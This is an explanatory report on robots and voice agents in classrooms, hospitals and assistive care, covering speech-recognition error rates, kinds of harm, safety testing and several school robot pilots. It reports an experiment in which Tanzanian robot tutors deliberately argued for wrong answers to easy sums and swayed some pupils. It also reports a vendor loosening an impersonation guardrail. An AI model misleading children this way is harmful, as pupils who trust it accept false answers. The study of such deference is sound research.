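# Robots and virtual agents in classrooms, healthcare and assistive care: what goes wrong, how safety is tested, and what assurance requires

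## The systems, the people who use them, and how they fail

An embodied agent, such as a robot or a talking toy, is an AI system that has a physical body and senses and acts in the same space as people. A virtual agent has no body and converses with people through a screen, phone or app. Schools, hospitals, care homes and private households now use both. Most newer agents depend on a language model, an AI model that generates text. Its output often determines what the agent says or does next. Many of these newer agents are also multimodal, meaning they use more than one kind of input or output, such as speech, images, touch and movement.

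In Finland, preschool children play a word-guessing game, three at a time, with a talking robot that gives the clues and turns its head to whoever is next. Sundstedt, Wingren and colleagues (2025) describe in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Robot-Assisted Learning of Morphological Structures* how they built this system, TalBot, for children with language disorders and children still learning the language of their school. In a children's hospital in Baoding, China, a four-year-old tapped the screen of a rabbit-shaped robot and asked for the toilet, and the robot led the way, according to People's Daily Online's *大忙しの病院のロボット「職員」* (2026). At home, a person whose hands cannot manage a keyboard or a light switch talks to an assistant on a phone, which has no robot body. Alsayegh and Masood (2025) point out in *Benchmarking Commercial Speech Recognition and Multimodal Large Language Models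 on Dysarthric Speech* that for many people with motor impairments, voice is the best or only way to operate digital devices.

Hospitals and care homes mostly turn to these machines because they are short of staff. Anna Oh of Norbert Health, which makes a care robot for facilities in New York and Chicago, says a single nurse may have up to 40 older patients (Infobae, *Este robot cuida y acompaña pacientes de más de 65 años*, 2026). PYMNTS's *Robots Give Hospitals More Capacity Without Adding Beds* reports that a medical assistant at an Indiana cancer centre used to spend at least 90 minutes a day walking specimens to the laboratory, and that NEURA Robotics projects one bed-moving robot will free more than 1,300 staff hours a year. Both PYMNTS figures come from robot suppliers.

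Individual attention is also scarce. A speech therapist who plays the guessing game has to invent clues on the spot, fill them with the grammatical form the child needs to practise, and manage turn-taking. Sundstedt and colleagues suspect that a robot could do this better than a person, but have not yet tested this. For older people, the hope is that robots will provide company. *Barriers and enablers for the deployment of large language model-based conversational robots* (Shankar, Bundele and colleagues, 2025) cites a projection that 2.1 billion people will be over 60 by 2050, many of them with less social contact than before. Disabled people at home want independence, such as being able to turn on a light without asking anyone.

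### From a spoken request to an action

A typical agent handles a spoken request in five stages. A microphone captures the sound. A speech recogniser turns it into text. A language model takes the text and produces a reply, a command or both. A guardrail then passes or blocks the result; this is a filter, instruction or check meant to keep the agent's words and actions within set limits. Finally, a speech synthesiser speaks the reply or a motor carries out the command. If the input comes from a camera, a vision-language model (a language model that also takes images as input) can handle the second and third stages.

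One turn of the TalBot game illustrates the chain. The robot had asked for a striped animal, often orange and black, that lives in foreign countries. A child answered "tigel", which the recogniser, a Microsoft Azure service, transcribed as "dig". The language model, ChatGPT, still began its reply with "Almost correct! I think you mean 'tiger'", and added two labels, one for an excited face and one for the end of the turn. The robot spoke the reply, made the face and turned to the next child. As a safeguard, the model was tasked with steering off-topic talk back to the game, and adults in the room were ready to step in if a child kept sharing personal details.

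Newer "audio-native" models process sound directly, without transcribing it first. Companies still tend to prefer the older approach, in which a recogniser transcribes the speech first, mainly because engineers can inspect the transcript, according to *Proactive for Uncertainty* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026).

Every earlier mistake in a system has more serious consequences when the last step is a robot's physical action. *Multimodal Embodied Agents* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes five differences between robots and software agents. A robot senses only part of its surroundings, cannot reliably rehearse an action in simulation, often cannot undo it, has to keep pace with events, and may have no way to confirm that the action worked.

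### How errors add up

Suppose that each of the five stages is right 95% of the time and that a mistake in one has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are right is

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95^5 ≈ 0.77

so nearly one request in four goes wrong somewhere. For the whole chain to reach 95%, each stage would have to be right about 99% of the time. Conversation multiplies the problem again: ten requests in a row would all go through cleanly only about 8% of the time.

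The stages of a real system are not independent. In the tiger exchange, the recogniser failed but the outcome was still right because the language model had the clue. Even without such repairs, the 95% figures show only that the overall success rate is between 75%, if no two stages fail on the same request, and 95%, if all the stages fail on the same requests.

The dependence between stages that matters most for safety comes from a common cause, such as slurred speech or a noisy ward, which can degrade several stages at once for the same person every time. In an invented example with five stages, each stage is right 99% of the time for four users in five, but only 79% of the time for the fifth. Average accuracy is 95% per stage and 82% for the whole chain, which looks better than the 77% expected if errors were independent. But the 82% average hides the difference between the first four users,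 who get a correct result 95% of the time, and the fifth, who gets one 31% of the time.

An early stage can also lose information that a later one needs. Jung and Choi (2026), in *Analyzing Error Propagation in Korean Spoken QA with ASR-LLM Cascades*, turned 1,500 written questions into synthetic speech, added noise, and gave the speech recognizer's transcripts to four language models. When about 7% of the characters were wrong, the models kept about 96% of their score on perfect text. When half were wrong, they kept about 67%, and the stronger models lost roughly the same share as the weaker ones. Warning the models in the prompt that the transcript might contain errors did not help. In one example, the transcript of a question about the Qing dynasty's calendar said "first dynasty" instead, and the models could not recover the original name by reasoning. An audio-native model with a similar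 language component did better at every noise level, though the study tested only one such model.

The same loss can affect commands. In *Robustness of Text-Only Adapted Speech LLMs for Spoken Semantic Parsing* (2026), a recogniser turned "Heat down" into "Feet down", and the language model behind it picked the wrong object and action. A model that worked directly from the sound often recovered the intended command, but it made other errors, such as changing a request for "rap" to "rock". Peng and colleagues note that confidence scores typically miss words the recogniser has dropped, so they offer limited protection against errors such as a dropped "not", which leaves a fluent sentence with the opposite meaning.

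Noise can cause harm even when a voice agent recognises every word correctly. *Voice Agents under Acoustic Stress* (Ivry, Chang and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that mistake a bystander's remark for a correction from the user, and others that act on "fifty" before the user has finished saying "sorry, fifteen".

The best measurements of the whole chain come from customer service. *τ-Voice* (Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 278 tasks by text and by voice. GPT-5 completed 85% of them in text. Voice agents from three companies completed 31–51% with clean audio and 26–38% with noise, varied accents and interruptions. All three were audio-native, so removing the transcription step had not removed the difficulty. Progress since then has been quick. ZenML's *LLMOps database* (2026) gives a figure of 67% for April 2026, up from 30% in August 2025. However, the callers in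 this benchmark are simulated customers, and customers are much easier to understand than most of the people in this report.

### Speech recognition for children and for impaired speech

Robustness is how well a system keeps working when users, inputs or surroundings differ from those it was designed for and tested with. For speech recognition, the usual measure is the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and added words divided by the number of words the person said. Good systems stay below 5% on typical adult speech.

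Xu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Joint ASR and Speaker Role Diarization with Child-Adult Interactions*, provide the cleanest comparison of error rates for children and adults, because both speak in the same recordings. They further trained OpenAI's Whisper speech recogniser on such conversations. During play with three- to five-year-olds, the error rate was 48.4% for the children and 19.8% for the adults. In clinic interviews with somewhat older children, about half of them autistic, it was 35.0% for the children and 8.4% for the adults. These rates also count words that the system attributed to the wrong speaker. A standard version without the extra training had error rates above 90% on both sets of recordings.

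Other speech recognition error rates vary widely with the task. *Improving Child Speech Recognition and Reading Mistake Detection by Using Prompts* (2025) reports about 9% for Dutch children reading aloud, and 8.1% with a suitable prompt. *Arabic Little STT* (2025) reports 66% for Arabic-speaking children with one of the largest Whisper models. *GigaSpeechBench* (Tu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 systems on ten hours of children's English from online videos; the best had an error rate of 17.9%, and GPT-4o Transcribe had 35.9%. The best result for older adults was 13.5%. The benchmark had no matching set of ordinary adult speech, so its results show how often current systems fail these speakers, but not how much of that is due to age.

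Dysarthria, a loss of muscle control over speech, can result from cerebral palsy, Parkinson's disease, motor neurone disease or a stroke. Alsayegh and Masood tested eight commercial speech recognition services on recordings of eight dysarthric speakers in September 2025. Depending on the service, the error rate was about 1–8% for mild dysarthria, 18–32% for moderate and 52–69% for severe. Services that use a multimodal language model did no better than the others in the severe group. Within that group, the average error rate ranged from 49% for one speaker to 78% for another.

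The test used only eight speakers with head-mounted microphones, which is limited evidence, and newer models may well do better. A bigger gap for safety is that the test excluded every utterance shorter than three words, so it does not show how often these services would recognise "stop".

### Five kinds of harm

A hazard is a possible source of harm, and risk combines how likely the harm is with how severe it would be. These agents can cause five kinds of harm.

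Physical harm is the obvious risk with a machine that moves among people, so the Baoding robots stop or steer away when they meet a pedestrian. A virtual agent can also cause physical harm if it controls a device. Misrecognising "Heat down" as "Feet down" is a nuisance for most people, but it is dangerous for someone who cannot reach the thermostat or leave the room.

Informational harm occurs when someone believes or acts on wrong or misleading content. Auni, a robot in a Lima clinic, explains medical procedures in simple words to children with cancer, according to Diario Correo's *Auni*. Any simplified explanation can mislead, and a sick child is unlikely to notice the error.

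Robots can cause emotional harms such as fear, distress and one-sided attachment. An early design of the Norbert robot frightened residents, especially those with dementia. The bear face that replaced it has drawn affection instead. After several weeks, one older patient told the robot that she loved it and asked for its telephone number. Infobae presents this as a success, and it may have comforted her, but it also means that taking the robot away could distress her.

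The features that make an agent pleasant also increase the privacy risk. Norbert identifies residents by sight, has access to their medical histories and brings up details from earlier conversations, such as the name of a cat. TalBot stores much less, and its designers kept personal questions out of the game, but it sent the children's voices to Microsoft for speech recognition.

The last kind of failure, loss of service, can happen without any malfunction in the agent itself, as when a network fails, a contract ends or a supplier loses interest. PYMNTS reports that some hospitals now rent their robots instead of buying them. NEURA charges by the month for its bed mover, and Serve Robotics expects the Moxi robot to bring in $200,000 to $400,000 a year per hospital. A hospital's deliveries can therefore come to depend on a vendor's finances. Sony no longer makes Aibo, the robot dog that comforts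 patients at a hospital near Tokyo, and the supply now comes from owners who give theirs up, according to Báo Quảng Ninh's *Chó robot Sony góp phần xoa dịu nỗi lo của bệnh nhân*. Software can be withdrawn faster. *Three Invisible Failure Modes in Speech-Based Age Estimation for Child Safety* (2026) reports that OpenAI retired one of the models used in its studies before they could be rerun, and that the successor refused every question about whether a speaker was over 13.

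That study also shows how a guardrail can fail unnoticed. Some child-protection filters depend on an estimate of the user's age. From transcripts alone, Gemini and GPT-4o each estimated that more than half of a group of 8- to 11-year-olds were older than 13. Adding voice audio lowered the estimates, by 2.2 years in Gemini's case. A filter that uses only text can therefore treat a nine-year-old as a teenager without the child reporting the mistake.

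### Users who cannot serve as the last check

Ordinary voice systems rely on their users to catch mistakes. In the customer-service benchmark, agents were told to have callers spell names letter by letter, and to ask again if that failed. This is sensible with an adult who wants a refund, but a five-year-old with a language disorder cannot spell and may not realize that the system has misheard her word as "dig".

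Users in classrooms, healthcare and assistive care may lack the safeguards that a typical adult supplies without thinking. A resident with dementia may not spot a false statement. A patient in bed cannot step out of a robot's way. A child may not object to an adult-sounding voice. A person with severe dysarthria may object and get no response, because the speech recogniser fails on the objection just as it failed on the request. If voice is that person's only control, they have no other way to stop the system.

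Design can make this worse by encouraging over-trust, which means relying on a system more than its accuracy warrants. Norbert's makers tried several faces and chose the bear because residents accepted it, but the face doesn't make what the robot says more accurate.

### From benchmark to monitored use

Developers can test such a system in five steps, each closer to real life and more expensive than the last. A benchmark runs the system on fixed inputs with known answers. It is cheap and repeatable but covers only what its designers thought to score. Chen and colleagues reviewed 64 benchmarks for software agents and robots and found that only five directly test whether the agent can anticipate an action's effects, and only three directly test whether it can tell that the action worked.

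Simulation adds an artificial user or room. Ivry and colleagues propose a useful method for this step, in which the same agent attempts the same task twice, once with the original recording and once with a degraded copy, so that the difference in results measures the effect of the noise. They count an agent as failing if it places a wrong order and then cancels it, even if the right parcel eventually arrives. Tests of a robot arm near someone's face need the same strict scoring.

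In laboratory tests, real people take part under controlled conditions. TalBot's designers have worked with 13 children and 7 educators or trainee educators at this stage. They next plan a supervised field trial in preschools, with 15-minute sessions led by either the robot or an educator, followed by a feasibility study of 5 to 10 children with language tests before and after. In the last step, monitored use, the agent does its ordinary job while somebody records every adverse event, meaning any harm to a person during use or a trial, whether or not the device caused it.

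Not everyone follows the steps in order. Auni is already being used with young cancer patients, and its owner has not said publicly how many will use it. The steps should produce a set of operating limits, which are the stated users, places, tasks and conditions for which there is evidence of safety. A safety case, the structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, starts from those limits.

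### What a trial without harm proves

Suppose a trial ends and nobody has come to harm. The true rate of harm could still be well above zero, and a short calculation gives the limit. Let p be the chance of harm in one trial. If the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no harm in n of them is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that is still reasonably compatible with a clean record is the one at which such a record would turn up only 5% of the time:

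(1 − p)^n = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

If n independent trials produce no harm, the 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 3/n, which is known as the rule of three. No harm among 300 people is therefore compatible with a harm rate of one in 100, and supporting a claim of less than one in 1,000 takes about 3,000 people without harm. For 10 children, the top of the range for TalBot's feasibility study, the exact formula gives an upper bound of 26%, so even if no child in the study were harmed, the true rate could be about one in four.

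Trials of these agents easily break the rule's conditions. If 13 children each have 20 sessions, the 260 sessions are not independent, because a child who copes well on Monday will probably cope on Tuesday. The effective number of independent sessions may be closer to 13.

The rule also assumes that every harm is recorded. If staff notice only one harm in ten, a clean record over 300 people limits the rate of noticed harms to 1%, but the real rate could be as high as 10%. Falls are usually recorded, but quiet distress, a false belief or a leaked conversation may not be unless somebody checks for it. Harms to the patients least able to speak up are the most likely to be missed.

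The bound also does not carry over to different users or a changed system. If 30 of the 300 people had severe dysarthria, the limit for that group is about 10%, and if none did, the trial provides no evidence about them. When a supplier replaces the language model inside an agent, the earlier trials were of a different system, so strictly speaking n goes back to zero.

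## Robot tutors in the classroom

Social robots mainly talk and interact with people rather than move objects. In schools, most act as either a tutor, which guides a pupil through a task, or a peer, which seems to learn alongside the pupil. Few move around, so collisions are a minor worry. The bigger hazard is that a robot will give a wrong answer to a child who has good reason to believe it.

Rutatola, Ntahomvukye and colleagues (2026), in *Robot Tutors or Peers?*, deliberately made two robots give wrong answers and counted how many pupils went along with them. They worked in Tanzania, where an average of 51% of candidates failed mathematics in the national primary school leaving examination between 2012 and 2022. A rural teacher there may have more than 100 pupils and can give them little individual help, so even an imperfect robot tutor could be worth having.

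### Two robots in two Tanzanian schools

The 54 pupils, whose average age was 12.7, were in their final year at two government primary schools. Each had one session with a NAO, a small humanoid robot, while a teacher watched. The robot acted as a tutor for half of them and as a peer for the rest, and their teachers helped balance the groups by ability. Both versions used Microsoft Azure services to convert Swahili speech to text and back, GPT-4 to compose replies, and a laptop to show each question with its answer choices.

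As a tutor, the robot introduced itself as "Madam Mwajuma", stood slightly above the seated pupil's eye level, praised right answers and explained wrong ones step by step. As a peer, it called itself Mwajuma, said it was ten, sat at eye level and asked pupils to explain their reasoning before it commented on an answer. Most pupils in the peer group still saw the robot as a teacher because it knew too much for a peer.

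Each pupil worked through five word problems from past national examinations. In one, two children count oranges, and one calls out at every fifth orange and the other at every ninth. The pupil must find the number they call out together. Only 18–37% of candidates had solved these problems in the examinations. The researchers gave GPT-4 the correct answer and the solution steps for every problem to keep it from making mistakes.

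On written tests with five problems of this kind, the average score rose from 1.13 before the session to 2.86 after it. That is a large gain for a single session, but no group learned without a robot. Every pupil had just practised similar problems one to one, with illustrated solutions on the screen, and a human tutor or the laptop on its own might have produced some or all of the same gain. The robot also had an answer key. Without it, GPT-4 would probably have got some problems wrong, and the experiment did not test how those mistakes would have affected the pupils.

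The tutor group gained 2.02 points and the peer group 1.44. If the role made no difference, a gap at least this large would turn up about one time in eight (p = 0.13), so which role teaches better remains unclear. The tutor needed much less time, an average of 19 minutes compared with 36 for the peer.

### Wrong answers to easy sums

The sessions also included four sums that should be trivial at this age: 8 + 2, 15 − 10, 10 × 3 and 6 ÷ 1. The robot disagreed with every answer to these, giving the correct answer if the pupil was wrong and arguing for a wrong one if the pupil was right. For example, it argued that 10 × 3 is 13 because ten on one hand and three on the other make thirteen. The researchers told all the pupils about the deception immediately afterwards, and teachers went over the correct solutions.

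The pupils knew how to do such sums. In the written pre-test, 51 of the 54 (94.4%) got all four similar sums right, and the other three got two or three right. Yet 13 of the 54 (24%) later changed at least one correct answer to the robot's wrong one. With so few pupils, the true rate in schools like these could be from about 15% to 37%.

| | Tutor | Peer |
|---|---|---|
| Pupils | 27 | 27 |
| Answers to easy sums | 108 | 108 |
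| Answers changed after the robot disagreed | 21 | 15 |
| Changes from correct to wrong | 12 | 14 |
| Pupils who changed any answer | 9 | 8 |
| Pupils who gave up a correct answer | 6 | 7 |

The tutor's group changed more answers, but the peer's group changed slightly more from correct to wrong. Rutatola and colleagues conclude that the peer was more persuasive, because 93% of the changes in its group went from correct to wrong, against 57% in the tutor's group. But those percentages are shares of the changed answers, so they don't measure how many answers each group changed. The other nine changes in the tutor's group began with a wrong answer, which the robot was programmed to correct, so most were presumably improvements.

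A fairer measure is the share of correct first answers that each robot overturned. In the tutor group, at least nine first answers were wrong, which leaves at most 99 correct ones. In the peer group, at least one was wrong, which leaves at most 107. The tutor therefore overturned at least 12 in 99 (12%), and the peer at least 14 in 107 (13%). On this evidence, the two were about equally persuasive, and a friendly peer is no safer than a tutor when it makes a mistake.

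All 26 changes from a correct answer to a wrong one came from 13 of the 54 pupils, and ten of them made at least two such changes.

Most pupils recognised the robot's errors, and some enjoyed them. One thought a bad suggestion was a test of understanding and was pleased to have passed. The pupils who deferred to the robot all said they suppressed their doubts about the easy problems because it had been right about the hard ones. One pupil reasoned more exactly that the robot had congratulated every correct answer and objected only to wrong ones, so an answer it objected to had to be wrong. This reasoning was sensible, although it led the pupil to over-trust the robot.

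The experiment cannot show how much of this deference the robot itself caused, because no person or plain screen made the same mistakes for comparison. The setting may also have contributed, since Rutatola and colleagues describe Tanzanian primary schools as places where pupils often believe that the teacher is always right. However, they also cite an earlier experiment, from 2018, in which children conformed to a small group of robots even when they knew the robots were wrong.

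### Would a warning help?

Rutatola and colleagues suggest telling pupils in advance that the robot may be wrong and that they should check what it says. They also worry that pupils who cannot fully trust a tutor may learn less from it. They did not test the warning, but a short calculation indicates where it could work.

Let q be the chance that the pupil's own answer is wrong, and e the chance that the robot is wrong. Assume that the robot objects to every wrong answer, and objects to a right answer only when it is itself mistaken. When the robot objects, the chance that the pupil is wrong is

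q / (q + (1 − q) × e)

Pupils got about 2% of the easy sums in the pre-test wrong, so q = 0.02. Suppose a pupil thinks the robot errs on 1 problem in 100 (e = 0.01). If the robot objects to the pupil's answer, the formula gives a 67% chance that the pupil is wrong, and changing the answer is reasonable. If a warning raises the pupil's estimate of e to 0.1, the chance falls to 17%, and the pupil should keep the answer.

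On the hard problems, pupils were wrong 77% of the time before the session. If the robot is wrong one time in ten and objects to a pupil's answer, there is a 97% chance that the pupil is wrong. If the robot were wrong half the time, the chance would still be 87%. Pupils therefore do best to follow the robot on these problems, even though they will accept nearly all of its mistakes. A warning that the robot can make mistakes thus helps most on problems pupils can already solve, where they least need a tutor.

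The formula leaves out the robot's explanation, which an alert pupil can also judge. But the teachers in the study expected much the same pattern. Three of the four thought pupils could correct the robot, though only on problems whose solutions they knew. The fourth thought pupils would not correct it.

Most of the checking therefore has to be built into the system. The strictest version is an answer key, as in Tanzania, which limits the robot to teaching the prepared problems. *Teachy Mini* (Vonschallen, Kaufmann and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial of a looser version for university teaching. The desktop robot looked up passages in the lecture slides, named the slide it was using, and was instructed to admit uncertainty and never to invent a source. The 24 participants rated its behaviour as more responsible than that of a control robot with the same language model. They did not learn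 significantly more from it, although a study of that size would detect only a large difference.

A teacher can also have pupils practise doubting the robot. *A Humanoid Social Robot as a Teaching Assistant in the Classroom* (Sievers, 2025) describes a quiz in which a robot made statements about the nervous system, some of them false, and German pupils had to judge which were true. Nobody has yet measured whether pupils who play such a game become more sceptical of the robot outside it.

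### Delay, interruption and breakdown

Besides the wrong answers, the Tanzanian pupils complained that the robot was slow to reply and sometimes interrupted them. The two problems are connected because many voice systems treat a long enough silence as the end of a speaker's turn. A short limit cuts off a child who stops to think, while a long one delays every reply. Children pause a lot when they are working something out, and speech recognisers also make more errors with children than with adults.

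Sievers had the same problem with Pepper, a humanoid robot 120 centimetres tall, which he connected to GPT-4 and took to a ninth-grade biology class three times. Groups of four or five pupils spent about ten minutes with it in a separate room while the teacher taught the others. Pepper often missed all or part of what they said, and it could not tell a pause for thought from the end of a sentence. It worked better when pupils spoke loudly, clearly and without pausing. The true-or-false quiz worked well because it needed only short answers. Pepper was most likely to fail with longer answers, which would tell a teacher far more about what a pupil had understood.

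These breakdowns barely lowered the pupils' opinion of the robot. After the third visit, 18 pupils aged 14 to 17 rated its competence at around 24 on a scale from 6 to 30. Nine thought it had conveyed the material appropriately and nine thought so in part, while 16 called it, without reservation, a useful addition to lessons. Sievers presumes that the robot's subject knowledge outweighed its hearing failures. Visible glitches may therefore not teach pupils to be careful, and popularity with pupils is weak evidence that a robot is a good tutor. The trial did not measure what the pupils had learned and had no comparison group. Some pupils asked why they should not use their phones for a short research task, which would have been quicker.

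### Robots without invented feelings

The peer robot in Tanzania claimed to be ten years old and called the pupils its friends. Designers often give educational robots invented lives like this to hold children's interest. The University of Chicago's *To teach social-emotional skills, does a robot need to pretend* describes a study in which Lauren Wright, Sarah Sebo and colleagues tested whether the pretence helps. The study focused on social and emotional learning, which covers skills such as managing feelings and handling conflict. A robot that claims to have feelings of its own might seem most useful for teaching these skills.

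The 52 pupils from Chicago's public schools were in three groups. The first learned from robots that talked about fictional emotions and experiences, and the second from robots that kept to facts and said they had no feelings or friends. The third had only the regular lessons. Both groups with robots improved more than the third. Pupils with the factual robots often engaged more deeply with the lesson's vocabulary and the language of problem-solving. Wright suggests that the invented emotions may have distracted the first group or made those pupils less comfortable using the lesson's terms.

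This study included a group without robots, which makes its design stronger than the Tanzanian one. It still cannot separate the effect of the robot from that of extra attention, because the robots taught one to one and the regular lessons were for the whole class. The comparison between the two kinds of robot avoids this problem. It suggests that designers can stop making robots pretend to have feelings without making the teaching less effective. A robot that admits it has no feelings also gives a child less reason to grow attached to it.

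### Salamanca's $57,590 humanoid

In June 2026 the school board in Salamanca, a small city in western New York, agreed to buy a humanoid robot called Sally from Realbotix. The city lies entirely within the Seneca Nation's reservation, and its school district has about 1,300 pupils, 79% of them economically disadvantaged. *Rural NY School District Will Be One of First to Bring Humanoid* (Manno, 2026) gives the price as $57,590, including an avatar of Sally that pupils could use on their laptops. The robot was to have silicone skin, long brown hair and a moving face and upper body, but it would stay seated. Realbotix was still building it when the article appeared in July.

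The superintendent, Mark Beehler, had a reasonable case for the robot. He told the Associated Press that his pupils have to travel one or two hours to see new technology, and that a robot in the building could draw some of them towards technical careers (*New York school pauses plan to deploy humanlike AI robot teacher*, Los Angeles Times, 2026). He also argued that pupils get around bans on AI, so schools should teach them to use it properly. The district planned to start slowly, in one classroom, with the software open only to teachers and to pupils in the last two years of high school, according to WKBW's *Salamanca Superintendent sets the record straight on AI-powered robot*.

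Manno's story about the plan appeared on 14 July. On 24 July the state education commissioner, Betty Rosa, wrote to the district that her department remained worried about the effect of a humanoid robot in a high school classroom. Hours later the district put the project on hold to work on stronger data privacy agreements with the state, as Manno reported in *Western New York School District Hits Pause on Robot Teacher Amid Scrutiny* (2026). Realbotix's chief executive, Andrew Kiguel, responded that he respected any decision the school made and encouraged thorough checks, according to News From The States' article of the same title. The project was still on hold in early August.

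Much of the public argument was about Realbotix's sister company, which has a stake in a maker of sex dolls. The two businesses say they share no staff, premises or technology. Parents can reasonably ask about this connection, but it has little bearing on whether the robot would teach well or keep pupils' data safe.

Rosa's more useful objection was that nobody had settled what the robot was for. The district had assured her staff that it would have no part in classroom instruction, yet a presentation to the school board called it a "tutoring platform". Beehler told WKBW that Sally would act "sort of as a tutor, after hours". Realbotix advertised individual tutoring and homework help around the clock. These uses have different hazards. A teacher is present when pupils take a robot apart in a robotics course, but not when an avatar answers a 16-year-old at midnight. Without a stated use, the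 district could not set operating limits, and nobody could test whether the product stayed within them.

The claims about data also conflict. The Salamanca City Central School District promised in *Preparing Students for Tomorrow While Keeping Learning at the Center* that the system would not collect personally identifiable information, record audio or video, or send data to Realbotix. But Kiguel told Manno that pupils would give the robot an identification code so that it could look up their learning data and resume the previous day's conversation. That requires storing conversations under each pupil's code. Realbotix later told the Associated Press that any information linked to a student would stay encrypted and under the district's control, which implies that such information would exist. These statements are compatible only if "does not collect" means that the company cannot see the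 data. The district can still see it, and in a school this small an identification code does little to hide a pupil's identity.

The district's description of how Sally works raises a similar doubt. According to its announcement, the robot is "fundamentally different" from tools such as ChatGPT, uses only material the district has loaded, and answers "I don't know" to anything else. Yet Kiguel offered real-time translation in over 100 languages, feedback on photographs of homework and lessons on whatever interests a pupil. A fixed store of approved curriculum cannot do those things, so the product almost certainly contains a general language model. Running such a model locally keeps data on the premises but does not prevent mistakes. Training it to answer "I don't know" may reduce them, and a test on a few hundred curriculum questions would have measured the effect, but neither the district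 nor Realbotix pointed to one.

The public evidence about safety consisted of a few conversations. Kiguel told the avatar that he wanted revenge on a bully, and it advised him to tell a trusted adult. In *I Interviewed Realbotix's AI Teaching Assistant. Here's What Happened*, Manno (2026) told it a similar story and got much the same advice. Both answers were sound, but by the formula behind the rule of three, two good answers in a row are compatible with a failure rate as high as 78%. Realbotix also planned automatic alerts to administrators when a pupil mentioned suicide, self-harm or other flagged terms. Such alerts miss pupils who describe the same thing in other words, and in spoken conversation they also miss any flagged word that the speech recogniser gets wrong.

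There was even less evidence about learning. Beehler acknowledged that Realbotix was new to schools. The partnership began after a former colleague of his met an investor at a dinner. The district planned to judge the pilot mainly by what pupils and teachers thought of it. Pepper did well on that measure even though it misheard much of what pupils said.

New York State United Teachers (NYSUT), the state's main teachers' union, raised these gaps in its *Letter to Commissioner Betty A. Rosa* (2026). The union asks who has verified that no data leaves the campus, how long the district would keep conversations, who is responsible for a wrong or inappropriate reply, and what independent evidence shows that students learn better. The union has an interest in protecting its members' jobs, and it also mocks the robot for being unable to do cafeteria duty, but its serious questions are still valid.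 A district could answer most of them in writing before it signs a contract.

### Altus Schools' two Amecas

Altus Schools, a chain of charter schools in San Diego, helps pupils who have fallen behind to catch up. It spent $500,000 on two Ameca robots from the British company Engineered Arts, according to Voice of San Diego, a local news organisation. Each robot is 6 foot 2, with a grey silicone face and a transparent skull, and runs on ChatGPT. Pupils began meeting them in January 2026. A letter to parents said the robots would stay until autumn 2026, according to Financial Express, but officials told Voice of San Diego that the pilot had no set end.

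Cathryn Rambo, the dean of academic studies, hopes to see statistically meaningful improvements in measures such as standardised test scores. She also hopes that contact with an advanced robot will inspire pupils, a disproportionate number of whom are poor, homeless or disabled. By June, Altus had no hard data on performance. Altus asks pupils to describe the robot in three words before and after they use it. The most common word is "creepy", though some pupils no longer use it afterwards.

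A reporter watched one lesson, in which two middle school pupils interviewed the robot as the inventor Nikola Tesla. The robot interrupted a girl in the middle of her first question. The robot and the children then kept cutting each other off, and each interruption led to another pause. The robot also spoke too fast for the pupils to take notes, so they had it repeat its introduction three more times. Rambo called the lesson clunky and noted that it was her first attempt at it. She ended by reminding the pupils to always check the robot's facts. Rutatola and colleagues propose the same warning, but it is weakest in a lesson like this one, where pupils ask questions because they don't know the answers.

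Engineered Arts had restricted impersonation because it could lead to inappropriate content. At the Altus school's request, an engineer relaxed this guardrail so that the robot could play people in "gray areas", such as the rapper Tupac Shakur and Bill Clinton, while some others stayed off limits. When someone asked the robot about Tupac's songs while it was playing him, it answered in bland generalities about struggle and hope. The exercise carried some extra risk and taught the pupils very little about Tupac.

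Of the robot's four personas, "Remi the wellness coach" worries critics most. Wayne Holmes, who studies AI in education at University College London, called the use of a robot for mental health support "frightening beyond all words". Altus describes something much milder, such as study tips for a pupil who is anxious about finals. Rambo said that staff would never put a pupil who was upset about an argument with a parent in front of the robot, and staff also stay in the room. But the pupil decides what to bring up. Someone who asks about exam nerves may go on to mention not sleeping, or trouble at home, so a robot presented as a wellness coach needs a tested way of handing over to an adult.

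To protect privacy, Altus promises that the robot records nothing and loses its memory after every interaction. This avoids Salamanca's problem with stored conversations, but without a record nobody can later check what the robot told a pupil. The school depends on whichever adult was listening. The promise also covers only the robot, and pupils' words have to go to ChatGPT's outside servers before the robot can answer them.

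Holmes told Voice of San Diego that no independent evidence at scale shows such tools to be safe or effective. Holmes is right about scale, since the Tanzanian and Chicago studies had 54 and 52 pupils. Both tested robots that taught prepared material one to one, so their results offer little support for a six-foot robot that improvises as Nikola Tesla. Neither study compared a robot with the same software on a screen, so they can't show whether Neil Selwyn of Monash University is right to dismiss the physical robot as a spectacle. Salamanca had bought Sally in both forms and could have run that comparison, and Altus could run it for the price of a few laptops.

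### Rules for AI in schools

The teachers' union NYSUT points out that no New York rule required anyone to review Salamanca's robot, Sally, before the district bought it. A news story and a commissioner's letter stopped the project. State law does require privacy agreements for pupils' data, and the state has prohibited facial recognition in schools since 2023. Realbotix said it would leave facial recognition out of Sally, and the union asked whether anyone had verified this.

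A bill that the state legislature passed in 2026, S9051-B, would go further by banning unsafe "AI companion" features for minors. The union says these include pretending to be human or to feel emotions, taking the role of an authority figure, and drawing on what a child said in earlier sessions. Realbotix had promoted its tutor's use of earlier sessions as a benefit. In late July the bill was awaiting the governor's signature, and if she signed it, it would take effect on 1 January 2027, halfway through the pilot's first school year. However, a school tutor might not count as a companion under the bill's definitions.

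The UK Department for Education revised its product safety standards for generative AI in January 2026. They are guidance for products in England's schools and do not bind either American buyer, but they are a good benchmark. Under the standards, suppliers should filter harmful content throughout a conversation, log pupils' questions and the product's answers, alert staff to possible safeguarding problems, and test with a realistic range of users. The 2026 revision added standards on pupils' cognitive, emotional and social development, and it discourages suppliers from presenting products as people.

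Salamanca's planned alerts and content filters would cover part of this list if they work. Altus's robots would fail on logging because they keep no record. Neither buyer has published tests with realistic users. Both robots look human by design, and Kiguel has said that his company aims for robots and AI that are "indistinguishable from humans". Norway, by contrast, has nearly banned generative AI for elementary school pupils, according to Financial Express.

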